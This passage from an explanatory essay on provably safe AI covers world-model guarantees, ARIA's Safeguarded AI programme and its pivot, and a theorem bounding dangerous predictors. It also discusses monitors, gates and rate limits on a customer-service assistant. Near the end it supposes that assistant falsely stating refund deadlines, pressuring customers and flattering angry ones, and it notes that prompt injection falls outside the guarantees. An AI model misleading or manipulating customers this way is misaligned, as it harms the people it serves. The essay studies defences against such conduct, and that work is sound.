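Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification within the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = one in a million, that is 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps, but only 37 percent over a million. Second, they argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry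 out complicated plans, which implies that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least involves stating them explicitly.

The last reply seems right, since a tester also assumes that future use will resemble the test. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker, because an attacker needs a model of the world good enough for one plan to succeed, while a proof has to cover every plan.

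Other defenders accept many of the practical difficulties but draw the opposite conclusion. They think future AI systems will attack infrastructure through any weakness they can find, and that only proof can rule out every route open to a given class of attackers. They also expect better AI to make proofs easier to produce. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a supporter of the approach, treats Dickson's post and Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the two most substantive critiques.

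The critics' case is strong for guarantees about advice, medicine or the economy, but much weaker for guarantees about a closed system whose rules its owner wrote. Dalrymple and colleagues list tasks of the second kind as early targets, such as ensuring that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain pathogens. Hatfield-Dodds has a point even there, because the proof about the gate is of little use without threat modelling, which in this case is the company's list of other routes to its data.

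#### What had come of it by late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run Safeguarded AI, the best-known programme in this area, since mid-2024. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

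The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, explained that he had cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems because he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway as AI advanced. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for writing and checking proofs, and extended the tools' scope from physical control systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cyber security, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

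Ammann's plan describes aims and funding, and reports no AI system that works under a guarantee of the kind proposed in 2024. The strongest practical result it cites comes from HACMS, an older programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Verified components such as the seL4 operating-system core withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA was still looking for projects in the autumn of 2026, with proposals due by 31 October and decisions by 30 November, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The ARIA programme runs until 2027, so it may yet deliver more.

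A new approach uses unpredictable models without weakening the guarantee. A model writes a program together with a proof that the program is correct, and a small checker accepts the program only if the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. A model that samples its output may need many attempts to find a valid proof, but a correct checker will reject any invalid one. Most of the remaining risk is in the specification, where Ammann expects people to focus their attention.

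### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A model that honestly predicted consequences could assess whether a piece of advice will do harm, which no gate can do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Yoshua Bengio was also a core author on the 2024 proposal.

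Their design has three main features. First, software rewrites the training data so that most statements become records of what somebody said. For example, "This medicine is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that this medicine is safe", and the predictor separately assigns a probability to the medicine being safe. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating what people say or telling them what they want to hear.

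Second, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A model that was still rewarded for correct predictions after its release might learn to forecast a bank run, because the forecast would help cause one. Bengio and colleagues train on a fixed set of data, so the model gets no reward for causing what it predicts. They call the resulting predictor "disinterested".

Third, before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much the answer would raise the risk of specified harms compared with giving no answer. If the increase exceeds a limit, the system withholds the answer.

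The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped, before any training, by how well they fit the training data. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The chance in this theorem comes from the training process, which could have produced a different predictor, and not from sampling.

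Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small. They consider only harms that would require many coordinated errors or very large errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the danger on 40 separate questions, and half of all predictors err on each. If the errors were independent, only one predictor in a trillion would make all 40 errors. C should be small because nothing in the training rewards making these errors together.

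The inequality is much less doubtful than the claim that R and C are small. Errors in a neural network are often related, so a single blind spot could cause all 40 underestimates at once. Bengio and colleagues allow for accidental links between danger and what training favours, but they must assume that these links are limited. They also state what the data-rewriting software must achieve but don't give a finished method for achieving it.

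They are explicit about what the argument does not establish. It leaves out:

- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power
- deliberate misuse by people
- hostile questions and prompt injection
- the safety of agents that use the predictor as a component
- several predictors that interact

The guarantee is also relative to the best estimate that the data support. The theorems don't establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise a given danger. This limitation is close to Hatfield-Dodds's objection about world models. For the company, the exclusion of prompt injection matters most, because its assistant reads messages from strangers all day.

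### Harm through permitted actions

Even with a correct gate and an attentive approver, the assistant can do damage without calling the delete function. It can falsely tell a customer that a refund deadline has passed, talk a customer into keeping an expensive contract, or make a dispute worse by agreeing with everything an angry customer says. Each of these involves only sending messages, which the company has to permit.

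Amer and colleagues say that their result about an ideal follower of instructions is not a theorem about persuasion, so it doesn't rule out software that can detect harmful persuasion. The practical problem is that nobody has a precise definition of harmful persuasion for a monitor to apply.

The company can replace some judgments about meaning with checks on named actions. It could have the billing program calculate every refund and insert the amount and deadline into the reply, so that the assistant never writes them. More strictly, it could let the assistant choose only from 200 replies that its lawyers have checked. A monitor can enforce that rule exactly. However, a checked reply can still be wrong for a customer, and the restricted assistant loses much of what made a language model attractive.

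Limits on quantity are easier to enforce because the gate doesn't have to recognise which actions are wrong. If it lets the assistant change at most 20 records an hour, a faulty update or a successful attack can spoil no more than 480 records in a day. Similarly, a cap on the daily total of refunds limits the loss, whatever reasons the assistant gives for paying them.

For everything else the assistant writes, the company has to rely on measured failure rates and correct mistakes afterwards. Amer and colleagues want anyone who proposes such a system to name the people who can question and repair it. A customer who lost a refund through bad advice needs an employee who can read the conversation, pay the money and change the assistant's instructions.
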